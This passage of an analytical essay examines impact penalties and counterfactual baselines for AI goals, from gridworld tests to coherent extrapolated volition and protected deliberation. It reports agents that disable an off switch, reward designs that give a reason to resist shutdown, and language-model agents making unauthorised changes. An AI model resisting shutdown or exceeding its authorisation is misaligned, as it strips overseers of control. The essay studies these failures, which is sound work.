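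Another of their tests suggests a drawback of counting only lost options. In this gridworld, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when relative reachability or a related measure counted only losses, but left it alone when the measures counted changes in both directions. This is probably because an agent that stays on gains options, and the loss-only measures do not penalise gains. A designer who removes the penalty for rescues in this way may therefore also remove the penalty for resisting shutdown.

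*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) provides evidence from a more complicated world. Its agents move around a 26-by-26 grid of cells that live, die and spread by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, and earn points for creating or removing particular patterns. Some levels contain fragile green patterns and "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random. To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compared the cells after an agent had acted to those in a run where it did nothing. For training, they used a simpler penalty for differences from the starting state, which doesn't require simulating the whole world.

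In one task, agents had to remove patterns on levels with spawners. Without a penalty, they completed 76% of the task on average. Side effects on the yellow cells were 0.09 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, about what random variation would produce. With the penalty set to λ = 0.5, these side effects rose to 0.91, because the agents destroyed new growth to keep the grid as it had been at the start. Damage to the green patterns fell only from 0.28 to 0.23. With λ = 1.5, the agents caused almost no side effects but completed only 1% of the task. The penalty did not always cause interference. When agents had to create patterns instead, side effects on the yellow cells were 0.09 at λ = 0.5.

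### Wanted and unwanted offsetting

An AI should sometimes undo its own effects. Vika gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it on the way out. Under the stepwise baseline, the open door is already part of the default when the agent leaves, so the agent has no reason to close it. In a more serious example, an agent accelerates along a road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. With inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized for the predicted accident when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by braking and may even be penalized for it.

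The same thing could happen at the dam. Suppose there is no storm this time, but the AI has to open a gate to repair a turbine, and the water will flood the town by evening unless the AI closes the gate again. The repair earns 10, the distance between the outcomes with the town flooded and dry is again 8, and λ = 1.

| Plan | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the turbine and leave the gate open | 2 | 2 |
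| Repair the turbine and close the gate | 10 | −6 |

The numbers are the same as in the rescue, but here the inaction baseline gives the better outcome. Under that baseline, the AI undoes its effects in both cases, so it protects the town it endangered here but floods the town it saved in the rescue. Under the stepwise baseline, it leaves its effects in place, which preserves the rescue but also lets the flood it caused continue.

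Lindner and colleagues distinguish unwanted from wanted offsetting by how the effect being undone relates to the task. Offsetting is unwanted when it undoes a consequence of completing the task, such as the vase being safe, and wanted when it undoes something the agent did only as a means, such as opening the door. They conclude that neither baseline is satisfactory, because the inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting and the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

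Vika proposes keeping the inaction baseline and putting the distinction into the task reward. The agent would earn its reward only in states where the task remains done. At the dam, the AI gets the 10 only if the town is still dry at the end. The lasting rescue then scores 10 − 8 = 2 and the rescue that the AI reverses scores 0, so the AI leaves the gate closed. In the turbine case it still closes the gate, because an open gate doesn't help the turbine stay repaired. This works well in both cases, but the AI still rescues the town only if λ is below 1.25.

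Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the task's harmful side effects. Many tasks have no finished state that a designer could reward. And an agent that continues to earn rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down. They suggest instead using a causal diagram to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, and letting the agent offset everything else. This would keep the town dry and still allow the AI to close the gate after the repair. But it would also prevent the AI from undoing harmful consequences of the task, such as damage to the power grid if the repaired turbine overloaded it.

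Naiff and Goel suggest that a designer might allow offsetting only for a short period after each action, because people make plans around changes that have lasted. If the AI opened the gate an hour after the rescue, it would cause the flood it had just prevented. Opening it twenty years later would also drown people who had moved to the valley because it was safe.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

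All these baselines except the starting state are based on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues argue that this is often true, for example of a cleaning robot, but not for tasks that need continuous control. If an AI driving a car on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash. The stepwise baseline is especially vulnerable because it is calculated at every step as if the AI let go of the controls. The ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the AI took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

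If the baseline includes a car crash, the AI may be penalized for avoiding it. Wainwright and Eckersley observe that the least disruptive choice might then be for the AI to take its hands off the wheel. Smaller harms can also go unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving on a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway.

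The baseline could be a safe default, such as following the road, instead of doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design such a policy, but warn that this takes time and isn't always possible. In a comment on Vika's post, Alex Turner suggested training a simpler AI to represent what should normally happen, and measuring impact against that. Both approaches require someone to decide what normal conduct is, which is easier for driving than for preventing wars.

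The opposing view is that an AI does not cause a disaster by failing to prevent it. Another commenter on that post asked whether an impact measure should treat a baseline in which someone dies differently from one in which nobody does. Vika replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what ought to happen. Its purpose is to exclude effects the agent did not cause. If someone would have died without the agent being deployed, that death would not count as part of the agent's impact.

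A good reason for this view is that an AI penalized for every death it could have prevented would have a reason to control everything that might lead to one, including other people's choices. The interference in Sushi is a small example. Formal theories of harm also have to pick a default action, and they run into similar difficulties.

But the reply assumes that the outcome is the same whether the AI does nothing or was never deployed, and people may prepare differently in those two cases. Suppose the town used to employ an engineer to close the gate, and dismissed her when the AI took over. If the AI now does nothing, the town floods. If nobody had deployed the AI, the engineer would have kept the town dry. Measured against the baseline where the AI was never deployed, the AI receives a penalty of 8 for letting the flood through and no penalty for closing the gate, so it will save the town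 without any extra reward.

When the AI has taken over work from people, the better baseline is usually a world in which nobody deployed it. The same applies to the 10% row of the running example. If governments cut their own pandemic defences because they rely on the AI, an idle AI might leave the world with a 15% risk of disaster. The risk in the baseline without the AI would still be 10%, so the AI would have to remove the five points of risk that this reliance added. Reducing the risk below 10% would still lower its reward, because nobody would have prevented those disasters without it.

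### Comparisons in recent work

The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests it in a gridworld inspired by the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child inside. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. In one layout, a vat with a person trapped inside blocks the shortest route. Without an impact penalty, the agent freed the person 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat was in its way. With one, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%.

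Tong and colleagues then added a reward for improving the trapped person's prospects, which the agent estimated from its own experience of getting stuck in vats. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and in a similar layout with an empty vat, the agent left the vat intact about 99% of the time. A penalty that counts only losses, as theirs did, can still apply to a rescue, because breaking the vat permanently removes some of the agent's options and the penalty does not include what the trapped person stands to lose.

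Impact penalties can also be one part of a larger design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five goals for an AI. Low impact comes fourth, after deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, and ahead of the task. The penalty compares each action with an imaginary one that leaves the world as it is. If a flood is coming, the AI's actions are compared with a town that stays dry, which is closer to the starting-state baseline than to what would happen by default. The ranking gives people the final say, since the AI first waits for their approval. But they may not know about the flood, and the truthfulness goal does not require the AI to tell them, because Nayebi's formula gives an AI that sends no message the same score as one that sends only true messages.

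*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the value of the world without the AI as a floor and defines an agent that falls below it as detrimental. How catastrophic a shortfall is depends on its size relative to the drop from the floor to a second value, that of a world whose history has nothing to do with human preferences. In the running example, the world without the AI is worth 0.46, so if the second value is 0, an AI that leaves a world worth 0.23 has gone halfway down. Under this definition, preventing a flood counts as a benefit, and watching it happen counts as neither a benefit nor a harm. However, the definition is meant for analysis and, like Carey and Everitt's conditions, depends on people's true preferences.

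Researchers have mostly studied the side effects of AI agents built on language models by testing finished systems, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one such test, with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It compares each agent's changes with what the user authorised, not with what would have happened without the agent. Of 2,211 runs with eleven models, 15.2% included an unauthorised change. The figure was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question first.

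Training methods can also leave inaction unpunished. *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising agents for specific bad actions that a computer can check, and never for failing to make progress, because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. When agents were trained with a penalty and no reward for results, their success rate fell to zero in every run. As with the dam, any reason to prevent a disaster has to come from the reward.

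A default agreed in advance could deal with the driving problem, at least for familiar jobs. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing an agent's actions much as an insurer prices risks, by measuring each action's effects against a null action. The contract fixes this null action beforehand, so the operator can't choose a more convenient one after seeing the price. For a car, the null action might be slowing down and pulling over.

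Authorisation is another way to handle the dam. An AI with permission only to run the turbines would break the rules by closing the gate, however many people it saved, and asking first would help only if someone answered before the water arrived. The town could instead authorise the AI in advance to close the gate whenever a flood threatens, and to do nothing else without asking. The AI could then save the town without being penalised for the difference this makes, and the narrow permission would limit its conduct. This works for dangers that people can foresee and describe, but a new kind of pandemic might require measures that nobody thought to authorise.

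## When humanity would have chosen badly

The last danger in the running example is the lasting bad choice, which has a probability of 20% and a value of 0.3. Permission agreed in advance does not help here, because the people who would have to give it are the ones making the mistake. An accurate forecast of what they would do includes the mistake, but a forecast of what they would want after enough thought might not. A designer whose AI consults a counterfactual world has to decide which forecast it should use.

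### What people choose and what they want

Yudkowsky explains the difference between a decision and a volition with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. His decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. A friend who gave him box A would have done what he asked without helping him.

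A person's volition can differ from their decision even when they aren't missing a fact. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred means to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, but he admits that this is a bigger step than correcting a guess about a box. He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person's present self. Fred would agree about the box at once but would need a long argument to agree about Steve. At the greatest distances, he would not understand his own volition at all.

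Yudkowsky thought that someone helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too willing to interfere in someone's life "for their own good". He thought different precautions would apply to an AI.

The same idea can be put as a formula. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility U(w) of a world w as how good the writer would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should then choose the action a with the highest

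E[U(w) | do(a)].

U has a definite value even if nobody carries out the reflection, just as Fred's volition was for box B before anyone told him where the diamond was.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal applies this to everyone alive. The AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, which corrects mistakes like Fred's guess, and if they thought faster. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week of thought. The AI also models people as closer to the people they wish they were, which removes Fred's hatred. Finally, it models them as having "grown up farther together", because people develop through contact with others, and that contact is part of what makes them kinder.

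The AI acts only where the resulting wishes cohere, meaning they agree strongly enough. This differs from a majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. A preference counts for less if it is muddled, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not, or if the AI cannot predict it. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability spread. Where spread is large, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. In an example he later gave on Arbital, people all want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should protect them from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

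In the running example, free people reach a good outcome in two thirds of the cases and make a lasting bad choice in the other third. These are different possible futures of the same people, so the split is a case of spread. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's rule would probably try to keep people from committing themselves permanently before they had settled the matter, rather than impose either outcome.

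### Vetoes and the Last Judge

The proposal makes it easier for a distant future self to forbid something than to order it. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. That chance may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

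This asymmetry handles lasting bad choices best. If later selves would regret making an institution permanent, the AI only has to prevent that one step, and most other futures remain available. However, two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided that they might not belong in the AI's initial goal. A rule that requires compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also requires compromise, and he did not want the programmers' first attempt to be that hard to improve. Leaving the rules out would mean that the veto survived only if the extrapolated people chose to keep it.

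Yudkowsky also considered appointing a Last Judge, someone known for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI began and answer only yes or no. But a good future would contain things that horrify a judge from the present. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether they should abolish slavery if this was where it led. A judge's horror is therefore weak evidence that people have chosen badly.

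Yudkowsky reasoned that until someone sets the AI irrevocably in motion, anyone in charge can say no and leave humanity no worse off than before. In the running example, saying no returns humanity to a world worth 0.46. A judge who rejected a disturbing future worth 0.50 would lower the expected value by 0.04 and would probably believe she had averted a disaster.

The programmers may stop the process but not steer it. If the first definition fails, Yudkowsky would allow them perhaps three tries in all. Choosing among three results gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thought they should be extremely reluctant to go that far.

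### A cruel majority

Yudkowsky conceded that people might stay cruel however far the AI extrapolated them. Suppose 80% remain selfish and only 20% care about fairness. The majority would not vote for its own misery, but it might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. It might also vote to exclude the other 20%, or to ensure they grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky called this a real possibility but refused to design the process to prevent it, because he thought programmers who adjust the process until the result looks right have taken the decision away from humanity.

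Weighing preferences by strength partly helps. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that vegans should not need to seize control of the process to protect animals, because few people would gain much from hurting them. Suppose 80% of people want the freedom to torture, and the other 20% each oppose it ten times as strongly. The opposition then has a weight of 0.20 × 10 = 2, against 0.80 × 1 = 0.8 in favour, so the proposal fails. But Yudkowsky also wanted a large enough majority to be able to rewrite the rules of the process without compromise. A majority with that power could change the weights first and then legalise torture.

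A designer might instead have the different groups bargain, which requires a baseline of its own, namely what happens if they fail to agree. In the original version of a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, each party to the bargain then has a random chance of becoming dictator. A note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the flaw. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, failing to agree is worth

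0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

Everyone else would do better to accept a settlement worth 0 than to let a random dictator decide, so the 1% could demand all the world's resources in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky accepted this as sufficient reason not to use the random dictator as a baseline.

### When the AI shapes the future it consults

The regress that Yudkowsky noticed in 2004 bears directly on lasting bad choices. Write o for what the AI does and F(o) for what people would want in the future that follows. The designer would like to have

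o = F(o),

so that the people whom the AI's conduct has shaped would approve of that conduct. There may be several solutions. If the AI makes an institution permanent, people who grow up under it may approve, and if it keeps the matter open, they may approve of that instead. The equation gives no reason to choose one over the other. There may also be no solution, as with the person who wants a banana only when he doesn't have one.

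Removing the AI from the imagined future removes the circularity, but it brings back the dangers of the world without the AI. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that if the AI did nothing, in a thousand years everyone might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains. Those people would probably be content with the result, and nobody today would want to take instructions from them. He suggests counting only changes of mind that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. This deliberately makes the extrapolated people a poor prediction of anyone who will ever live.

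A designer still has to define what counts as understanding better. As Yudkowsky points out, it is circular to ask how you would define wisdom if you were wiser. But you can ask how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster. You can then ask how someone wiser by that standard would define it, and repeat the step while keeping track of the growing distance from your present self. This avoids the circularity because each step starts from someone already defined, though a mistake in an early step affects every later one.

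### Christiano's hypothetical person

Christiano's 2012 formalisation places the deliberation inside a mathematical model of one person's brain, where nothing the AI does can interfere with it. The model is defined by an exhaustive search for one that explains a set of brain scans, and the person it describes is given T, a computer of unlimited power. The deliberation ends by outputting a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. With T, the person can simulate the AI and its world, judge how the AI behaves, and set the number accordingly.

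Christiano's *Formalizing value extrapolation* (2012) and the discussion below it describe how the person inside might first build a pleasant place to work and then a community, perhaps from copies of themselves or from people in simulated worlds like Earth. No outside rival or pandemic could reach them. Christiano wanted people facing a possible catastrophe to concentrate on surviving and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

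The AI never has to run this calculation. An AI that could reason as well as its designers would see that the person would object to torture, and would avoid it without knowing what else the person might conclude. One commenter tested this argument by replacing the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but does not let anyone feasibly recover it. The goal would be the same, because the definition could begin with a search for the data that matches the code. People who knew how the designers had made the definition could still tell that torture was bad, but the AI could not work this out from the definition alone. Christiano replied that the AI could use people's models of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubted that it could do either without already having a usable model of a person.

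The objection is persuasive because the AI has to act before it has worked out its goal. Another commenter feared that such an AI might destroy the human world while gathering resources, and only later discover that people had valued it.

The person inside might also choose badly. Commenters suggested that someone with unlimited computing power might retreat into pleasure and put off the work indefinitely, or that their values might drift over such a long time. If selfishness turned out to be the right morality, or a large part of what people value, the simulated people might have the AI serve them instead of the living. Christiano observed that anyone who found they had apparently infinite computers would realise they were themselves hypothetical, and he expected that this would change his own view of how much hypothetical people matter.

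The scheme therefore removes every row of the running example in which outside events decide the result. But the one person making the choice could still choose badly, in circumstances that nobody has experienced. Christiano thought the scheme was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

### Deliberation under protection

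Christiano returned to the problem in 2021 with colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group he had founded. Their report was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI to answer truthfully about things that it knows and its users cannot check. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* mentions that one part of the report sketches how to define a utility function from such answers.

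Suppose that the AI is comparing many possible futures, most of which contain later versions of its user. She asks about them and picks the one she would most trust to make the next decision. This will usually be herself tomorrow, in a future where she is safe and has had dinner. The AI predicts whom that person would pick in turn, and continues until it reaches someone who understands enough to judge its long-term plans. It then takes the action that this last person would like best. (Leake's QACI also passes decisions along a chain, but everyone in it lives through a version of the same past week.)

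Each person in the chain has to judge only what happens to her over a day or so. The AI doesn't have to foresee what she will eventually value. Until people make up their minds, it can keep them safe and acquire resources and influence that they could use for almost any purpose. This is protected deliberation, in which people reflect while an AI defends them, and their conclusions define its goal. It assumes that their AI can keep them safe and reasonably happy without falling behind less careful AIs.

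Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, asked Christiano why he had changed the 2012 design. Christiano answered that an AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried that hypothetical people very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The new version requires predictions only about people who live in the real world with an AI defending them. Ideally, nobody in the chain would have reason to suspect that they were helping to define the AI's goal.

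As with QACI, small risks add up over a long chain. If each daily handover has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a lasting error, the chance of at least one is 31% over ten years and 84% over fifty. The ARC report accepts this risk because people face it with or without an AI. Everyone depends on having made reasonable choices the day before.

Manipulation is harder to accept. The report describes a hypothetical ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer, that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips. She would find nothing wrong with any single day in between. The suggested remedy is to compare many futures that look equally good to her now. If she comes to love paperclips only in the future with that advertisement, the AI should distrust the result.

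This comparison can also rule out the right answer. Suppose that most possible mixtures of gases in the air would slowly drive people mad. Sanity would then be the exception across all the futures. The report therefore gives extra weight to conditions close to those humans are adapted to. It explicitly rejects giving that weight to the default future, because skilled manipulators might already be at work there. This is a serious objection to consulting the unedited baseline, even if no rival ever takes control by force.

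### Wei Dai's objections

Dai doubted that the AI could make the necessary predictions. Each person picks a favourite from many possible futures, so the chain may end in a future that the AI considers very unlikely. An AI that seeks power only has to understand the likely ones. Christiano replied that he wanted people to delegate to others very similar to those who would actually exist. He was wary of strange future humans partly for Dai's reason and partly because they might behave unexpectedly.

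Dai also asked how the AI would get an opinion from the last person in the chain, who would be busy with her own life. Copying her into a virtual room and explaining the problem would bring back the drawback of the 2012 version, since the copy would know her situation was not real. Christiano proposed asking people only what they want for their own future. If the AI finds that it can't give them this, perhaps because it gathered too few resources early on, it goes back and considers a different course. People never have to evaluate the whole history that led to their situation.

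Christiano conceded that the strong form of this idea probably fails. Someone late in the chain may become wiser and see that an early decision was wrong. If she says so, the AI will choose a different course today and she will never exist, so she has a motive to say she is satisfied. He did not know how to solve this, although he thought many other proposals had a worse version of the same kind of problem. The problem is especially awkward for lasting bad choices, because the people best placed to report one often owe their lives or positions to it.

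### Whether to correct humanity at all

People who work on protected deliberation tend to see it as an alternative to correction. In a reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a member of the research team hopes that AI will give people the time and safety to work out what they want. On this view, people should decide when and how AI takes part in their reflection, without competition forcing the choice. Every proposal the writer had seen for replacing ordinary moral deliberation seemed really bad to them.

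Another participant in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* had the opposite worry. People have wants they would prefer not to have, and an AI that served those wants could make them permanent. Some people truly want to get ahead by hurting others and would resist any attempt to change them.

One reason to let people make their own mistakes is respect for self-government. A population controlled by a wiser guardian has not chosen its institutions, even if they are better than the ones it would have chosen. Another reason is that people learn from mistakes. One of the options Yudkowsky lists for helping Fred is to let him open the wrong box, so that he takes more care next time.

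There is also a practical reason, which is that whoever corrects humanity will make mistakes too. In the running example, suppose a guardian identifies bad choices correctly 70% of the time, and wrongly condemns good ones 30% of the time. That matches Yudkowsky's guess that he would get three rights in ten wrong. If overriding a bad choice raises its value from 0.3 to 1, and overriding a good one does the reverse, the net gain is

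0.20 × 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.40 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.014.

The guardian would take control of humanity's future and raise its expected value from 0.46 to about 0.47, excluding any harm from the loss of self-government. A slightly less accurate guardian would lower the expected value.

Now suppose that the guardian can only delay a permanent choice and ask people to reconsider. Say that they correct half of the bad choices it catches, and that delaying a good choice costs 0.05. The gain is then

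0.20 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.40 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.043,

or three times as much, even though the delay fails to prevent half of the mistakes it was meant for. These numbers favour delay because a false alarm costs so little. If a rival were likely to take over during the delay, the result could easily be different.

The best argument for intervening is that the choice would bind people who did not make it. Self-government gives a group a strong claim to make mistakes that it will bear itself and can later undo, but much less of a claim to make decisions that also bind a dissenting minority and every later generation. If people in one century make an institution unchangeable, for example, they take away later generations' right to choose.

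Giving each individual a separate say would not solve the problem. A self-described libertarian who corresponded with Yudkowsky objected that a collective process could coerce people who had never agreed to it. Yudkowsky replied that a collective process can later hand power to individuals, but a process that begins with separate individuals has no way to revise the rules between them. He also argued that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated only the infant's wishes might turn it into something else entirely. The programmers would still be making a choice if they left that decision to the infant.

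### Error and disagreement

If an AI may correct errors but must respect disagreements, its designer needs a way to distinguish them. For example, a society might be about to make a hereditary ranking permanent for one of the reasons below.

| Why people support the ranking | Would true information change their minds? | Would the lower ranks agree to it? |
|---|---|---|
| They believe that the lower ranks feel less pain | Yes | No |
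| The upper ranks know the facts and like their position | No | No |
| Schools have taught everyone to approve of it | No | Yes |

The false belief about pain is the same kind of error as Fred's guess, and people who disagree about morals can still agree on how to deal with it. On Arbital, Yudkowsky compares two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, but both might accept one that works out the mass from evidence. Similarly, people on both sides of the ranking could accept an AI that told everyone the truth about pain, and the AI would not have to override anybody.

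When the upper ranks know the facts, it is hard to say what they have got wrong. They might change if they reflected longer, or they might be like the selfish 80%. An AI could still be justified in blocking the ranking, but the reason would be that the lower ranks reject it. The designer would be protecting one group from another, and it would be misleading to call this helping the upper ranks see what they really want.

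Both tests fail in the schooling case, because everyone knows the facts and consents. A designer could use the remedy for the paperclip advertisement and ask whether people would approve of the ranking if they had been raised differently. If people would approve only after attending these schools, that is a reason for suspicion. But opposition to slavery also depends on upbringing, and it may be the less common view across all the societies that have existed. To use this test, the designer has to decide which upbringings leave people able to judge well, which is itself a moral judgement.

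She might do better to judge choices by whether they are permanent, rather than by the source of people's approval. The AI would share what it knows and delay any choice that people could not later reverse, even one that everybody supports. In the schooling case, the ranking could go ahead, but a later generation that came to doubt it could abolish it. This approach requires less moral judgement than identifying bad choices, but it still has drawbacks. Some permanent choices are good. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity might adopt a bill of rights that bound all its successors, even if they changed their minds, and a strict rule against permanence would prevent that too. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, such as when people die of a disease while others debate whether to release the cure.

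## Removing dangers from the baseline

A designer who wants to keep the dangers in an accurate forecast out of the baseline can edit the forecast. She can end it before the dangers arrive, delete a danger by hand, or count only the possible worlds that avoid it. She can also replace the forecast with a default, a statement of how things ought to go without the AI. Each method produces an edited baseline, and the methods suit different uses.

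| Edit | What the designer does | Use it suits best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the time span | Forecasts only the next month or year | Floors against sudden harm | Slow harm and later dangers drop out |
| Delete by intervention | Sets "rival inactive" by hand in the causal model | Floors | She must say what happens instead |
| Condition on survival | Keeps only worlds that escape ruin | Consulting | Survivors may be unusual people |
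| Substitute a default | Writes down a normal course of events | Narrow copying, floors for familiar jobs | Someone has to decide what is normal |

Shortening the time span, as Turner did when he limited "off" to a month or a year, seems to need the least judgement. Suppose the takeovers and catastrophes in the running example are spread evenly over ten years. A one-year forecast then contains a takeover in about 3% of worlds and a catastrophe in 1%, while the other 96% are still undecided. The result depends on how the designer scores the undecided worlds. If she scores them by how they are likely to turn out, the average is 0.46, the same as without the time limit. If she gives them a 1 because nothing has gone wrong yet, the floor for the year is 0.96, but an AI can meet it while planting a device that goes off in the thirteenth month.

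*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an agent that is itself short-sighted. It acts indefinitely, but at each step it plans using a model in which the world ends after N steps, so it never invests in a capability that pays off later. Mistakes in how its reward function values the distant future therefore do no immediate damage, and people could exploit its short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it. This agent would have no reason to plant the device unless doing so earned reward within N steps. It would also have no reason to start work on a rival that is five years away.

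### Edited floors

The simplest way to delete the rival is to cross out its row and rescale the others until they add up to 100% again.

| Baseline | Ruin | Lasting bad choice | Good outcome | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Rival removed | 14% | 29% | 57% | 0.66 |
| Rival and other catastrophe removed | 0% | 33% | 67% | 0.77 |

The gamble worth 0.50, which has a 50% chance of ruin, meets the unedited floor but falls below both edited ones. The plan worth 0.69, in which the AI stops the rival and then leaves people to choose, also falls below the floor of 0.77 because it does nothing about the other catastrophes. Under this floor, the AI may stop the rival only if it also prevents all of those catastrophes. Removing lasting bad choices from the baseline as well would leave only good outcomes and raise the floor to 1, which no real plan is likely to reach.

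Editing the baseline also restores a useful scale for measuring catastrophe. The measure from Marklund and colleagues makes sense only if the world without the AI is worth more than a world unrelated to human preferences. They call exceptions contrived, which seems fair for the present world, since people have spent centuries improving it. But if the rival had a 99% chance of taking control, the world without the AI would be worth 0.007, barely more than the 0 assigned to a world unrelated to human preferences. Removing the rival raises the value of the baseline to 0.66.

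Rescaling, however, is equivalent to conditioning on no takeover, so it assumes that the worlds where the rival would have won are otherwise just like the rest. A designer who instead intervenes by switching the rival off in the model has to work out what those worlds would have become.

| Where the rival's 30% goes | Floor |
|---|---|
| Wholly to other catastrophes | 0.46 |
| Wholly to lasting bad choices | 0.55 |
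| In proportion to the other rows | 0.66 |
| Wholly to good outcomes | 0.76 |

The rival might win mostly in worlds with weak governments and careless laboratories, and without it those worlds might fall to a pandemic instead. If they all did, the edit would not change the floor, and the gamble would pass again. In general, if the reassigned worlds have an average value of v, the floor is 0.46 + 0.30v. The gamble fails when v is above about 0.13, and the plan worth 0.69 passes when v is below about 0.77, so the designer can be quite wrong about v and still get both decisions right.

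Mistakes in editing the baseline matter more for an AI that copies it, because the AI tries to match every probability in the edited table. If only the rival is removed, rescaling raises the probability of another catastrophe from 10% to 14%, so the AI would have a reason to make that catastrophe four percentage points more likely. A designer who still wants a copying AI would do better to have it copy a narrow default, such as the keystrokes of a careful engineer.

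### Who survives in the edited world

A consulting AI needs people to consult, so the natural way to edit its baseline is to condition on human survival. But the survivors may differ from people today, and the difference may be the reason they survived. Some worlds survive by luck, while others survive because they are too poor to build dangerous technology or because a government watches everyone closely enough to stop them from building it.

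Suppose a fifth of the worlds without the AI have a government of this kind, and that 90% of them escape both the rival and other catastrophes. The remaining four fifths have open societies, of which 52.5% escape. Overall, 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.525 = 0.60 of the worlds survive, as in the running example, and

P(watched | survival) = 0.18 / 0.60 = 30%.

The share of watched societies has risen from 20% to 30%. If people there have learned to value order over privacy, their view gets 50% more weight than it had before the edit. The distortion grows with the danger, so conditioning on survival is least reliable in the worlds a designer has most reason to edit. If only 5% of open societies survived, for example, watched societies would make up 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%, of the survivors.

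Lucky survivors can also mislead the AI about risk. If people have carried out a reckless experiment ten times without an accident, a standard rule for estimating a risk after n safe trials, 1/(n + 2), gives about 8%. The true risk could be 50%, in which case only about one such world in a thousand would survive all ten trials.

These effects matter more for questions about values than for questions of fact. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking a predictor for safety research from a world after a nuclear war, which is defensible because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But this would be a poor way to find out what people want from the future, because the survivors would probably put food and safety ahead of almost everything else. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that people in a very unlikely world may suspect they are in a simulation. For example, a simulated Bill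 Gates might notice that someone was using his interview answers to run a company.

A predictor also can condition only on observations, not on survival, so "no rival took control" has to be replaced with something like "the newspapers report no takeover". If a victorious rival stays hidden one time in ten, it controls 3 / (60 + 3), or about 5%, of the worlds that meet this condition. If it always stays hidden, it controls a third of them.

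Intervening avoids the selection. If the designer blocks the rival and the pandemic by hand in every world, watched societies keep their original share of 20%. But people there may grow suspicious, like the developers whose launches a god prevents. (Protected deliberation has neither problem, but the people it consults no longer live in a world without the AI.)

### When someone else would have done the harm

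People who try to define harm face the problem of dangerous baselines on a smaller scale. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition: an event harms someone overall if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), turn this into a formula by comparing an action a with a chosen default action ā:

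h = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) max(0, U(y*) − U(y)), summed over outcomes y*.

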